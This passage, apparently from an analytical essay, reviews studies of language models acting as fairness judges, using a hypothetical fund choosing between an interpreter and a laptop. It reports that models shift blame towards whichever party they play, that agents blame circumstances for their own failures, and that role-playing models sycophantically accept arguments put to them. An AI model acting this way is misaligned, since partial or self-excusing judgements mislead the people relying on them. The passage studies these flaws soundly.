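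This is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than the researchers suggest. Someone who knows about mythical beings only from a paper on unicorns could reasonably expect messages from other mythical beings to have a similar effect. But generalizing this way could mislead a judge about real cases. An interpreter and captions would both fall under "support for deaf students", but only Ana can say how different they are to her.

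The researchers also tried to correct one of Claude's errors by telling it that people in sub-Saharan Africa are typically less satisfied than people in most other regions. Its estimates for four African countries improved, though a gap remained. Its estimates for countries elsewhere also changed, although the new information was not about them. Anyone who corrects a judge's view of one group should check whether its view of other groups has changed too.

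### Newer models and the missing differences

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, September 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries. The models had to answer the satisfaction question, on a scale from 1 to 10, "as that person would most likely answer it". The survey also asks people to place their household on one of ten income steps.

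| | Rise in satisfaction per income step | Spread within income groups (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 0.22 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.24 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.28 | 0.95 |

All six models came close to the real relationship between income and average satisfaction. But their estimates varied less from person to person than people's own answers did. The spread was 24 per cent smaller for Gemini and 53 to 60 per cent smaller for the others.

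Satisfaction varies more among poor people than among richer people, and the models' estimates had the same pattern on a smaller scale. The models also reproduced the greater variation among the unemployed and among people who feel little control over their lives. A judge could use these patterns to decide where it most needs further evidence. The people who apply to a hardship fund are likely to be those for whom a single estimate is least reliable.

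Powdthavee also ran a test much like the one for relevant sensitivity, giving Claude Sonnet 5 descriptions of 2,000 people with each of the ten income steps in turn. Its estimate of their satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per step, so the model responds to income alone. We can't tell whether that is the right amount, because nobody knows how satisfied these people would have been if their income had been different and nothing else had changed.

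Some compression is unavoidable when a judge has only a description to go on. If two people with identical descriptions rate their lives 4 and 8, the best single estimate for both is 6. More generally, if each estimate is the average rating of everyone who fits the description, then

variance of ratings = variance of estimates + average variance among people with the same description.

The estimates must therefore vary less than the ratings unless the description fully determines the rating. Powdthavee found that predictions from ordinary regressions also vary less than people's answers. A model could match the spread of people's ratings by making more extreme guesses, but it would then be less accurate. So Gemini's wider spread doesn't prove that it understands individuals better, and with only one estimate per person, Powdthavee couldn't separate real differences from random variation.

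*Too Categorical to be Human* found that eight models gave more uniform accounts than people did of what an emotion such as guilt involves.

### What compression does to Ana and Ben

If a judge compresses all four welfare figures towards 60, keeping only 40 per cent of each figure's difference from 60, its verdict need not change.

| | Ana, actual | Ana, estimated | Ben, actual | Ben, estimated |
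|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: interpreter for Ana | 90 | 72 | 30 | 48 |
| Y: laptop for Ben | 55 | 58 | 60 | 60 |

The totals are now 120 for X and 118 for Y, so maximising the total still favours the interpreter, but by 2 points instead of 5. Leximin still favours the laptop, because the worse-off person has 58 points under Y and only 48 under X. The main danger is mixing these estimates with figures from another source. If Ben reports his own welfare accurately while the judge estimates Ana's, her gain appears to be 14 points and his is still 30.

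The problem is more serious when the judge moves its estimates for each person towards the average for people with a similar description. Suppose students who fit Ana's description have an average welfare of 70 with an interpreter and 65 without one, because most of them follow captions easily, but Ana doesn't. If the judge again keeps 40 per cent of each difference from the average, it puts her at 78 with an interpreter and 61 without. Ben is typical of students without a laptop, so the judge gets his figures right.

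| | Ana, estimated | Ben, estimated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: interpreter for Ana | 78 | 30 | 108 |
| Y: laptop for Ben | 61 | 60 | 121 |

The laptop now has the largest total. The judge has cut Ana's gain from 35 points to 17 because she is unlike other students with the same description.

This mistake can also change the choice under leximin. In the earlier case where Ben already owns a good laptop, he is at 58 without the fund's help and Ana is at 55, so a judge using leximin should choose the interpreter. But the judge puts Ana at 61, so Ben looks worse off and the judge buys him the lighter laptop.

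Leximin depends on estimates for the people who are worst off, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues found the largest errors among people who rated their lives 4 or lower. A judge that shifts its estimates for these people towards the average will overestimate how well off they are.

### Do people do any better?

People are not especially good at this either, even when they try to imagine someone else's point of view. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which participants tried to read emotions from faces, detect lies, or predict what a spouse would like. Telling participants to take the other person's perspective did not consistently improve accuracy, which fell slightly overall, although 68 per cent of people in a separate survey expected it to help. Participants who were told to do this relied less on their own point of view, but what they used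 instead was no more accurate. In a final experiment, talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

This gives some reason to doubt that just telling a model to imagine being Ana would make its estimates more accurate, since the instruction adds no facts about her.

Medicine provides a higher-stakes test. Relatives often make decisions for patients who can't, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that, under one widely used standard, they should try to decide as the patient would. This standard resembles Harsanyi's principle of acceptance. To test how well people can meet it, researchers ask patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, then ask their relatives or other chosen representatives to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such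 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and representatives. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that a systematic review found 68 per cent accuracy. For studies involving dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent.

Figures like these can make representatives look better informed than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 pairs who considered treatments for a stroke. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and representatives were right 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, and representatives predicted it equally often. Two unrelated sets of answers with those proportions would agree about 95.1 per cent of the time:

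0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951.

A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The representatives knew what almost everyone wanted but could rarely identify the patients who wanted something else. In another scenario, kappa was slightly below zero.

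In the life-story study, each story was about equally likely to be chosen, so chance agreement was 50 per cent. GPT-5.4's agreement of 66 to 68 per cent therefore corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33 to 0.36. The tasks are too different to conclude from this that it would outperform relatives in a hospital. A model that did well on the stroke scenarios could have learned only what most patients want, so anyone testing an AI judge should include people with unusual preferences and score them separately.

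Evidence is mixed on whether earlier conversations help relatives. The review that reported 68 per cent accuracy found no significant benefit, but two of the dementia studies, from 1994 and 1997, did. Perhaps a general conversation about someone's wishes often doesn't cover the choice that later comes up. The fund can avoid that problem by asking Ana about the actual options, for example, how much she would miss in class with captions alone.

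### Finding the facts that matter

If the fund asks Ana to describe her situation, her answer will include many details irrelevant to the decision, and the judge will have to pick out the relevant ones. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in six models: Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the first experiment, the models and some members of the public responded to 12 published moral dilemmas, whose wording already pointed to what mattered. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and note what other information was needed. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of these tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

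The second experiment used 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded language and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 now did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. For Claude, the estimated chance that a rater would prefer its answer to the human one fell from about 53 per cent in the first experiment to 41 per cent. None of the models did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Gemini was better than the public at noticing what further information it needed.

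The comparison slightly favoured people, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each story but used each model's first answer. The raters may also have responded to style. They did not prefer the answers of professional philosophers to those of the public, which could mean that philosophers have no special skill here or that the ratings measure it poorly. All six models are much older than those Powdthavee tested, so current systems may not fail in the same way.

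The same method would suit an AI judge. Suppose Ana writes a page about her course and mentions, between her bus route and her timetable, that the captions run half a minute late, so discussions move on before she can join in. A judge that overlooks this might assume the captions serve her well, and the largest total would then wrongly favour the laptop. We could test for this by giving the judge two versions of the case, one with this fact in a short list and one with it in the middle of the page, and comparing its estimates.

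### Do the numbers fit together?

Even a judge that finds the relevant facts may give a different figure when asked in a different way. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026). They gave models a short description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question. In the first, they asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. In the second, they presented two items with prices and asked how much one price would have to change before the person had no preference between them.

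The answers should fit together. Suppose a model estimates that Ana would pay at most £900 for an interpreter and £500 for captions. If both cost the same, the price of the interpreter should have to rise by £400 before she is indifferent. If the model answers £250 to that question, no single set of values can explain both answers. The test assumes that the value of an item to someone, after paying for it, is

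U(x) − p,

where U(x) is the most the person would pay for item x, and p is its price.

Ford and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. They asked each question 15 times to separate real inconsistency from random variation. With three descriptions for each type of item, each model produced nine sets of answers. Five models gave inconsistent answers in all nine sets, and Qwen did so in four.

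The researchers also looked for the values that best fit all the answers. The remaining error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, depending on the model, and between 19 and 45 per cent for hotel rooms. In 2 to 13 per cent of the comparisons between the two types of question, the answers clearly favoured opposite options.

People are inconsistent about prices too, and we don't know whether the models are worse, because Ford and colleagues did not ask any people the same questions. The test also shows only whether a model's answers agree with each other, so a model could be perfectly consistent about Ana and still be wrong about her every time. Pounds are also not a fair common scale for two students, because the richer one can offer to pay more for the same benefit.

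Still, the inconsistency affects how a judge should report its estimates. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally well off financially, so the judge can reasonably compare what they would pay, and Ben would pay £300 more for a new laptop than for his second choice. Ana's gain is larger than Ben's if the £400 answer is right, but smaller if the £250 answer is right. The judge should ask both questions, report the whole range, and tell the fund that it can't yet rank the two gains. It could then ask Ana which figure is closer to her own view.

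## Does a model's verdict change when it takes one party's place?

A judge has to work out what each outcome is like for Ana and for Ben, which requires knowing their tastes and circumstances. Telling a model "you are Ana" gives it her tastes and circumstances, but also her interest in winning, which a judge should not have. Harsanyi's observer takes on her tastes and circumstances without that interest, because the observer never learns which of the two students to favor. Several recent experiments keep the facts nearly the same and change the model's place in the case or how the story is told to it.

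### Blaming the other side

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, used 131 disputes from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose disputes that had divided human readers. The models rated blame from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are), and human ratings averaged 3. In one test, GPT-4o and LLaMA-4-Maverick rated the disputes as an outsider, as the narrator, and as the other person in the dispute.

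| The model's place | GPT-4o | LLaMA-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Both models shifted blame to the other side. The average differed by about 1.5 points between the two roles, on a scale that spans 4 points. Reversing the order of the two answers moved the average much less, by 0.13 points for GPT-4o and 0.34 for LLaMA.

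Some of this change could reflect useful information, because the narrator wrote the whole story and putting a model in the opponent's place might bring up things the narrator left out. But ratings also moved in the narrator's favour when the model was put in the narrator's place, by 0.58 points for GPT-4o and 1.12 for LLaMA. New information can't explain that shift, because the model already had the narrator's account and being told to be the narrator added nothing to it.

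A similar shift appears when AI agents explain their own failures. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 records of failed tasks, written so that either the agent or something outside it could be at fault. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent reviewing its own work and once as an outside auditor.

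In the 100 records where two AI agents had worked together, the diagnosis changed with the role the model took in 26 to 39 per cent of cases. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because the changes mostly went one way. In 23 cases, GPT-5.1 blamed circumstances when it took the agent's role but blamed the agent when it took the auditor's. It did the reverse in only 3. In the records of an agent working for a human, GPT-5.1 rarely changed its diagnosis (6 cases out of 100), mostly because it blamed the agent in both roles.

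The same habit could distort a judge's estimates for Ana and Ben. A model speaking as Ben might blame his poor marks on his lack of a laptop, but the same model speaking as Ana might blame them on his laziness and conclude that a laptop would do little for him.

### The same story in another voice

A judge can also hear the same facts told differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 everyday disputes from the forum Am I the Asshole? and had one model rewrite them. Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or asked for more information. Some rewrites changed only a trivial detail, such as the weather, while others changed what the researchers call the point of view.

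| Share of verdicts that changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, repeated | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Trivial edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Changed point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |

The first row is a generous estimate of noise because it counts every dispute on which three runs did not all agree. The point-of-view rewrites have an effect about three times as large.

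It is less clear that point of view caused the changes in verdict. Both kinds of rewrite still tell the narrator's side of the story. One keeps the first person, removes the forum's slang and ends with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts, even though the posts were already in the first person. The other calls the narrator "the main person" and describes events in neutral language, and it changed 27.3 per cent. The models also chose from differently worded answers in each version. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing the forum's conventions. The 6-point difference between the two versions is a better guide to the effect of third-person narration, although neutral wording could account for some of it.

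Both versions produced fewer verdicts that blamed one side alone and more that blamed everybody or nobody. Of the 5,640 verdicts that changed, 1,852 went from clearing the narrator to at least partly blaming them, and 1,254 went the other way.

Models favoured the narrator much more when nobody asked them to judge. In a smaller test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models the story without instructions and used another model to sort the replies into the same categories. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 per cent to 9.2 per cent. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. A model can apparently side with the narrator without anyone assigning it a role, so a fund that let Ana describe her situation in a friendly chat but read Ben's case from a form would not treat them alike.

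Asking for an explanation before the verdict rather than after changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on the original posts. An AI judge that writes down its estimates before deciding may therefore reach different verdicts from one that decides first. The judge can still write down its estimates, but the fund should use the same order for everyone.

How people present themselves also affects the verdict, and not always in their favour. One narrator had tried to talk a girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. When the researchers replaced the narrator's closing question with a statement that the narrator had done nothing wrong, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. Across all the disputes, adding this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. An AI judge should not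 deny Ana an interpreter because she sounds too sure that she deserves one.

### Judging one's own share

Fair-division problems have exact criteria for what each party deserves, which the disputes about blame lack, so it is easier to see what a model's verdict depends on when it takes one party's place. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the place of one of four pirates who have divided ten pieces of treasure. The model receives a share but does not plan the division. It is told what each item is worth to it and which items it received, and then says whether its share is acceptable or whether it would like to swap with another pirate. The researchers also had 150 people answer the same questions.

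In one case, the whole treasure is worth $241 to the model and its own share is worth $58. Three criteria give different views of this share:

- Proportionality asks whether the share is worth at least a quarter of the total to the person who gets it. A quarter would be $60.25, so this share just misses.
- Envy-freeness asks whether the person would prefer anybody else's share. Another pirate's items are worth $93 to the model, so it has reason to envy that pirate.
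- Envy-freeness up to one item is more relaxed. Without a $40 diamond, the other pirate's share would be worth only $53, so this share passes.

A fourth criterion, the maximin share, is met when people get at least what they could guarantee themselves by dividing the treasure into four piles and receiving the worst one. Han and colleagues tested the two relaxed criteria with shares that failed a stricter one, so that they could tell the criteria apart.

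| Shares judged fair | People | DeepSeek-70B | Phi-4-14B | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 82% | 97% | 100% |
| Proportional | 66% | 58% | 64% | 47% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 42% | 19% | 1% |
| Envy-free up to one item | 39% | 34% | 22% | 4% |

People and models both accept envy-free shares most often and proportional ones next. People also accept many shares that meet only a relaxed criterion, but GPT-5.6-Terra almost never does, as if it applied one strict rule.

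Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, and Han and colleagues used another model to label the criterion in each answer. The criterion depended largely on the question. When a model was shown only its own share, it usually checked whether it had a quarter of the total. When it was shown every share and what each was worth to the others, and had to say whether its own was acceptable, it mostly checked for envy. When it could swap, it usually considered only its own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free. The people didn't write out their reasoning, so we can only infer their criteria from what they accepted.

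In the swaps, some models favoured their own side more than people did. People made swaps that helped the recipient and hurt the other pirate 72 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra made them 99 per cent of the time. People made swaps that helped the other pirate at the recipient's expense 17 per cent of the time, while Gemma-3-27B made them 2 per cent of the time and the other six models never did. However, DeepSeek-R1 made swaps of the first kind only 35 per cent of the time, about half as often as people, so being in the recipient's place does not make every model grasping. Most of the models were also far more likely than people to accept swaps that helped both sides.

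When Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors and other recipients, most models' answers changed little. The main exception was Gemma-3-27B, whose acceptance of envy-free shares fell from 75 per cent with pirates to 54 per cent with siblings and 49 per cent with burglars. But it also fell to 52 per cent when the recipients were still pirates and the treasure became a competition prize. Gemma's answers seem to depend on the wording in general, and not especially on who the recipients are.

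In the version that showed Phi-4-14B only its own share, its acceptance of proportional shares fell from 100 to 27 per cent when the recipients were refugees dividing relief supplies. The drop can't be attributed to the label alone, because someone who has just lost their home may need more than a quarter of a box of food and blankets.

Describing the recipient's character could have a large effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only its own share, it always accepted shares worth at least half the total. After Han and colleagues told it that it was a generous person who cared about others, it accepted only 37 per cent of these shares. It also began to accept some shares worth less than a quarter, which it had always refused before. These are sensible choices for someone playing a generous person, but they show that a few words in the instructions can change what Ana seems willing to accept.

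Envy-freeness also leaves out the part of extended sympathy that matters most here. Each person judges other people's shares by his or her own tastes, which is the mistake Ben made about the captions. If Ana gets the interpreter and Ben gets nothing, Ben has no reason to envy her, because he can hear and would not use an interpreter. The division is envy-free however badly he needs a laptop. If Ben gets the laptop instead, Ana may well envy him, since she could use one too. The criterion therefore favours the interpreter, whatever either student needs. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not account for need, and they leave the judgements of an impartial observer to future work.

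### Giving in to an argument

So far, taking a side has mostly made models more favourable to that side, though it can also make them give in too easily. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a forum where people post an opinion, invite replies and publicly mark any that change their mind. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models judged each reply in two roles. As the poster, they decided whether the reply had changed their view, and as an observer, they predicted whether it would change the poster's view.

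All eight models reported fewer changes of mind as observers. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were the most extreme.

| Share of all judgements | Playing the poster | Observing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a reply that had failed | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| Rejected a reply that had succeeded | 8.0% | 38.2% |

Since half the replies had succeeded, we can work out how often the model thought that a reply would. Playing the poster, it accepted

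50 − 8.0 + 37.6 = 79.6 per cent

of the replies. As an observer, it accepted

50 − 38.2 + 8.6 = 20.4 per cent.

The change of place reversed most of the model's answers without making them more accurate. The model was right 54.4 per cent of the time in the first case and 53.2 per cent in the second, only slightly better than chance.

Chen and colleagues think the role-playing models were sycophantic, meaning they tended to agree with whoever was addressing them. The argument was addressed to the model only when it played the poster, so as the observer it had nobody to agree with. People tend to show the opposite pattern and expect persuasive messages to influence others more than themselves.

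These results can be reconciled with the disputes about blame. Liu and colleagues asked a model in one party's place to assign blame, and it sided with that party. Chen and colleagues showed such a model an opposing argument and asked whether it had changed its mind, and it often said yes. A model playing Ana might therefore exaggerate her claim when it speaks first, then abandon it after hearing Ben's. If a judge simulates a bargain between them, as Levine and colleagues propose, the simulated Ana may agree to terms that the real Ana would refuse.

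### Sympathy for a defendant

An instruction to consider someone's situation can also fail. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In some versions, a sympathetic defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In others, the defendant showed no remorse and mocked the court. They also varied whether precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction. The federal judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant and did not reliably follow the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions.

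Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The defendant's character still had no significant effect on the verdict. GPT-4o often mentioned the defendant's good conduct and then dismissed it, writing in one opinion that his later efforts "do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". Two other versions of the instruction, including one that asked about remorse, did no better. The instruction's main effect, which nobody wanted, was that the precedent no longer made a significant difference to the verdict.

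*Judge AI* does not show that GPT-4o is incapable of extended sympathy. Its sympathetic defendant deserves compassion because of how he has behaved, whereas extended sympathy is a judgement about which position is worse to be in, and prison could be just as bad for a man who shows no remorse. The appeal depended on what the prosecution had to prove, so GPT-4o had good legal grounds for ignoring the defendant's character. The two defendants also had different names and nationalities, one a Croat and the other a Serb, so the experiment can't fully separate the judges' response to remorse from their response to those differences.

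The lost effect of precedent is more worrying for the fund. If the fund tells a judge to "consider how Ana feels", it should check that the judge still responds to other facts, such as whether Ben already owns a laptop.

### Asking from every position

If each role pulls the verdict towards its own side, a judge could take every position in turn and combine the answers, in the hope that the biases cancel out. Liu and colleagues report the ratings from each side separately, but we can average them. For GPT-4o, the average of the narrator's and the opponent's ratings is

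(3.30 + 1.82) / 2 = 2.56,

compared with 2.72 for the outsider. For LLaMA it is

(3.83 + 2.28) / 2 = 3.06,

compared with 2.71. The biases don't fully cancel, because GPT-4o moved further as the opponent and LLaMA moved further as the narrator. LLaMA's combined rating puts slightly more blame on the others, while its rating as an outsider puts more on the narrator. The average human rating was 3, so combining the roles brings LLaMA closer to people and takes GPT-4o further away.

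In a second experiment, Li and colleagues came closer to a full rotation, using failures whose causes they could check. An AI system had answered questions about financial reports and databases. When it got an answer wrong, the cause was external if it had lacked the necessary evidence, and its own reasoning if it had the evidence. Three models diagnosed these failures, first from a single viewpoint and then with prompts to act as a defensive agent or a critical reviewer. On the financial questions, the role prompts raised accuracy from 53 to 55 per cent for one model and from 50 to 53 per cent for another, but lowered it from 44 to 43 per cent for the third. The third model's diagnosis changed with its role in 53 per cent of cases.

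Training worked better. Li and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of explanations, one starting from the agent's defence and the other from the reviewer's criticism, that both led through the evidence to the same correct diagnosis. They then trained it further by rewarding correct diagnoses. The trained model was right in 71 per cent of the financial cases and changed its diagnosis with its role in 12 per cent. The comparison with the other models somewhat favours it, because the researchers had trained only this model on this kind of task. Without the reward for correct diagnoses, cases in which the model blamed circumstances when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the reviewer rose from 5 to 17 per cent.

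It would be hard to train a judge of fairness in the same way. Li and colleagues could look up whether the evidence had been missing, but nobody has an answer key for whether Ana without an interpreter is worse off than Ben without a laptop. A developer could still reward a model for reaching the same verdict whichever party's place it took, but a model that always split the money equally would get the full reward.

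It seems safer to combine estimates than verdicts. The judge could take each student's place only to describe how X and Y would be for that student, then compare the two descriptions without taking either place. This stops the model from understating the other student's claim, but not from exaggerating the claim of the student it is playing. If playing Ana adds 5 points to her estimated gain and playing Ben adds 11 to his, the judge will compare 40 with 41 and buy the laptop.

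The fund could measure how much of a role's effect comes from information. Suppose the judge chooses the interpreter in 90 per cent of runs when it takes Ana's place and in 40 per cent when it takes Ben's. Its answers from Ana's place mention that her captions run half a minute late, and those from Ben's mention that the library closes before he finishes work. The fund checks both facts, adds them to a single list that the judge sees in either place, and repeats the runs. If the figures are now 80 and 65 per cent, sharing the facts has removed 35 of the 50 points between them, and the remaining 15 look like partiality.

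The experiments so far give more evidence that taking a party's place makes a model partial than that it informs the model. Models changed their answers even when the role told them nothing new about the case, usually in favour of the side they were on. Only Chen and colleagues could compare a role-played answer with what the real person had done, and in their study the model with the largest shift was about as inaccurate in the role as outside it. Taking Ana's place may still help a judge think of questions it would otherwise miss, such as whether her captions keep up with the discussion. The judge should ask Ana those questions and ignore the verdict it reached while playing her.

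## How do models weigh one person's gain against another's loss?

An AI judge that has estimated all four positions correctly still needs a rule to decide between Ana and Ben, because Harsanyi's sum favours the interpreter and leximin favours the laptop. But people often just tell a model to be fair, and several recent experiments show how models decide in that case.

### Four meanings of a fair division

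In many of these experiments, a model is told how much each person values each item and asked to divide the items among them. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. We can call the two people Ana and Ben, and the items a desk, a printer and a chair.

| | Desk | Printer | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's value | 45 | 20 | 35 |
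| Ben's value | 35 | 40 | 25 |

Each person's utility is the total value of what they receive, and items can be left over. Four criteria lead to four different divisions.

| Criterion | Ana gets | Ben gets | Utilities (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare: the sum is as large as possible | Desk, chair | Printer | 80, 40 |
| Maximin: the worse-off person has as much as possible | Desk | Printer, chair | 45, 65 |
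| Equitability: the gap between best-off and worst-off is as small as possible | Chair | Desk | 35, 35 |
| Envy-freeness: nobody prefers someone else's share | Desk | Printer | 45, 40 |

Envy-freeness needs no interpersonal comparison because each person judges every share by their own values. If we multiplied all of Ben's values by ten, the same divisions would be envy-free. Equitability, like maximin, requires comparing levels across people.

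Equitability can conflict with leximin, although the two are easy to confuse. The equal division leaves both people at 35, and both would be better off with the envy-free division. Harsanyi's observer and a follower of leximin would therefore reject the equal division.

### What "fair" means to a model

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, gave three models tens of thousands of randomly generated problems. In the standard version, the model had to divide 15 objects "fairly" among five people and return the result without any reasoning. Every object had to go to somebody, which often makes envy unavoidable, so the main measure was envy-freeness up to one item, a weaker standard than full envy-freeness. A division that meets this standard scores 100 per cent, and lower scores mean stronger envy.

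| | Share of the largest possible total | Envy-freeness up to one item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Nash rule (largest product of utilities) | 86% | 100% |

Compared with the Nash rule, the models gained 6 to 8 points of total welfare and lost most of the protection against envy.

The models also seem to have treated the numbers as comparable between people, although nothing in the problems established a common scale. In the standard version, one person's values could add up to 450 and another's to 1,050. If Ana had the smaller total, Ben had the larger, and they valued the items in the same proportions, giving everything to Ben would produce the largest sum. As Cookson and colleagues increased the variation in these totals, the models kept total welfare high and their envy scores fell rapidly. Someone like Robbins's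 visitor could therefore get a larger share from such a judge by writing down bigger numbers.

The models divided things in much the same way whether they were described as objects for people, heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams, although each description was only a line long. The layout of the values mattered slightly more. Claude and Gemini achieved higher totals when each line listed everyone's values for one item instead of one person's values for every item, perhaps because this made it easier to see who valued the item most. If so, a model that falls short of the largest total may have failed to find it, rather than chosen a lower total for the sake of equality.

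Defining the goal helped, especially when the researchers left out the word "fair". When they asked for a fair division and defined envy-freeness up to one item, the scores improved but still fell as people's totals diverged. They then presented the same condition as a mathematical puzzle, with no mention of fairness or dividing goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores then held steady, while Claude still favoured the total. A fund that wants a particular rule should therefore write it out as a formula.

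### Making a division and choosing one

Hosseini and Khanna tested the same three models and Llama 3 70B on ten problems that people had answered in a 2007 study. The people cared much more about equality than the models did. One problem had exactly one perfectly equal division, which 32.6 per cent of people proposed. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

In another problem, three people had to share three items and 5 units of money. One way of giving each person an item leaves them with values of 45, 40 and 45, and the money can then bring the second person up to 45. This equal split made up 55.1 per cent of human answers, 8 per cent of GPT-4o's, 2 per cent of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's. Its total is 135. The largest possible total is 140, but reaching it would leave one person with no items.

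The results changed when the researchers asked the models to pick the fairest division from a list of four or five. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still chose it less than 2 per cent of the time.

The models' explanations suggest why GPT-4o and Claude changed. When they made their own divisions, they often handed out items one at a time to people who valued them highly. This tends to produce a high total or little envy but rarely equality, which usually requires searching through many combinations. Their own divisions therefore reflect how they solved the problem more than what they considered fair. Gemini and Llama avoided equality in both tasks, so their answers look more like a preference.

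Even the menu results don't show that GPT-4o or Claude follows leximin. In nine of the ten original problems, some other division would have made somebody better off than equality did, and nobody worse off. When the models made their own divisions, they proposed the maximin one mainly if it was also free of envy.

Both studies found that models seldom aim for equality when they have to work out a division themselves. Their results on envy differ. Claude's divisions were envy-free in 51.1 per cent of Hosseini and Khanna's trials, compared with 43.8 per cent for people, but the same model did badly on the weaker measure that Cookson and colleagues used. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Hosseini and Khanna's problems had three to six items, and the models could explain their steps and leave out an item that nobody wanted much. In both of their problems described here, each person's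 values add up to the same total, 100.

Cookson and colleagues' other results support this explanation. When there were as many objects as people, their models often gave everyone one object, even when this lowered the total. The models also did better at avoiding envy in 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where each person has 1,000 points to spread over the items.

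### Who gets the work?

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a longer simulation in which 20 models assigned questions to 12 smaller models over about 100 rounds. They measured fairness by how evenly each model spread the work, from 0 when one recipient got everything to 1 when all got the same amount. They measured efficiency as the number of correct answers relative to their cost, and multiplied the two measures in each simulation to get the overall score.

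| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the least work | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

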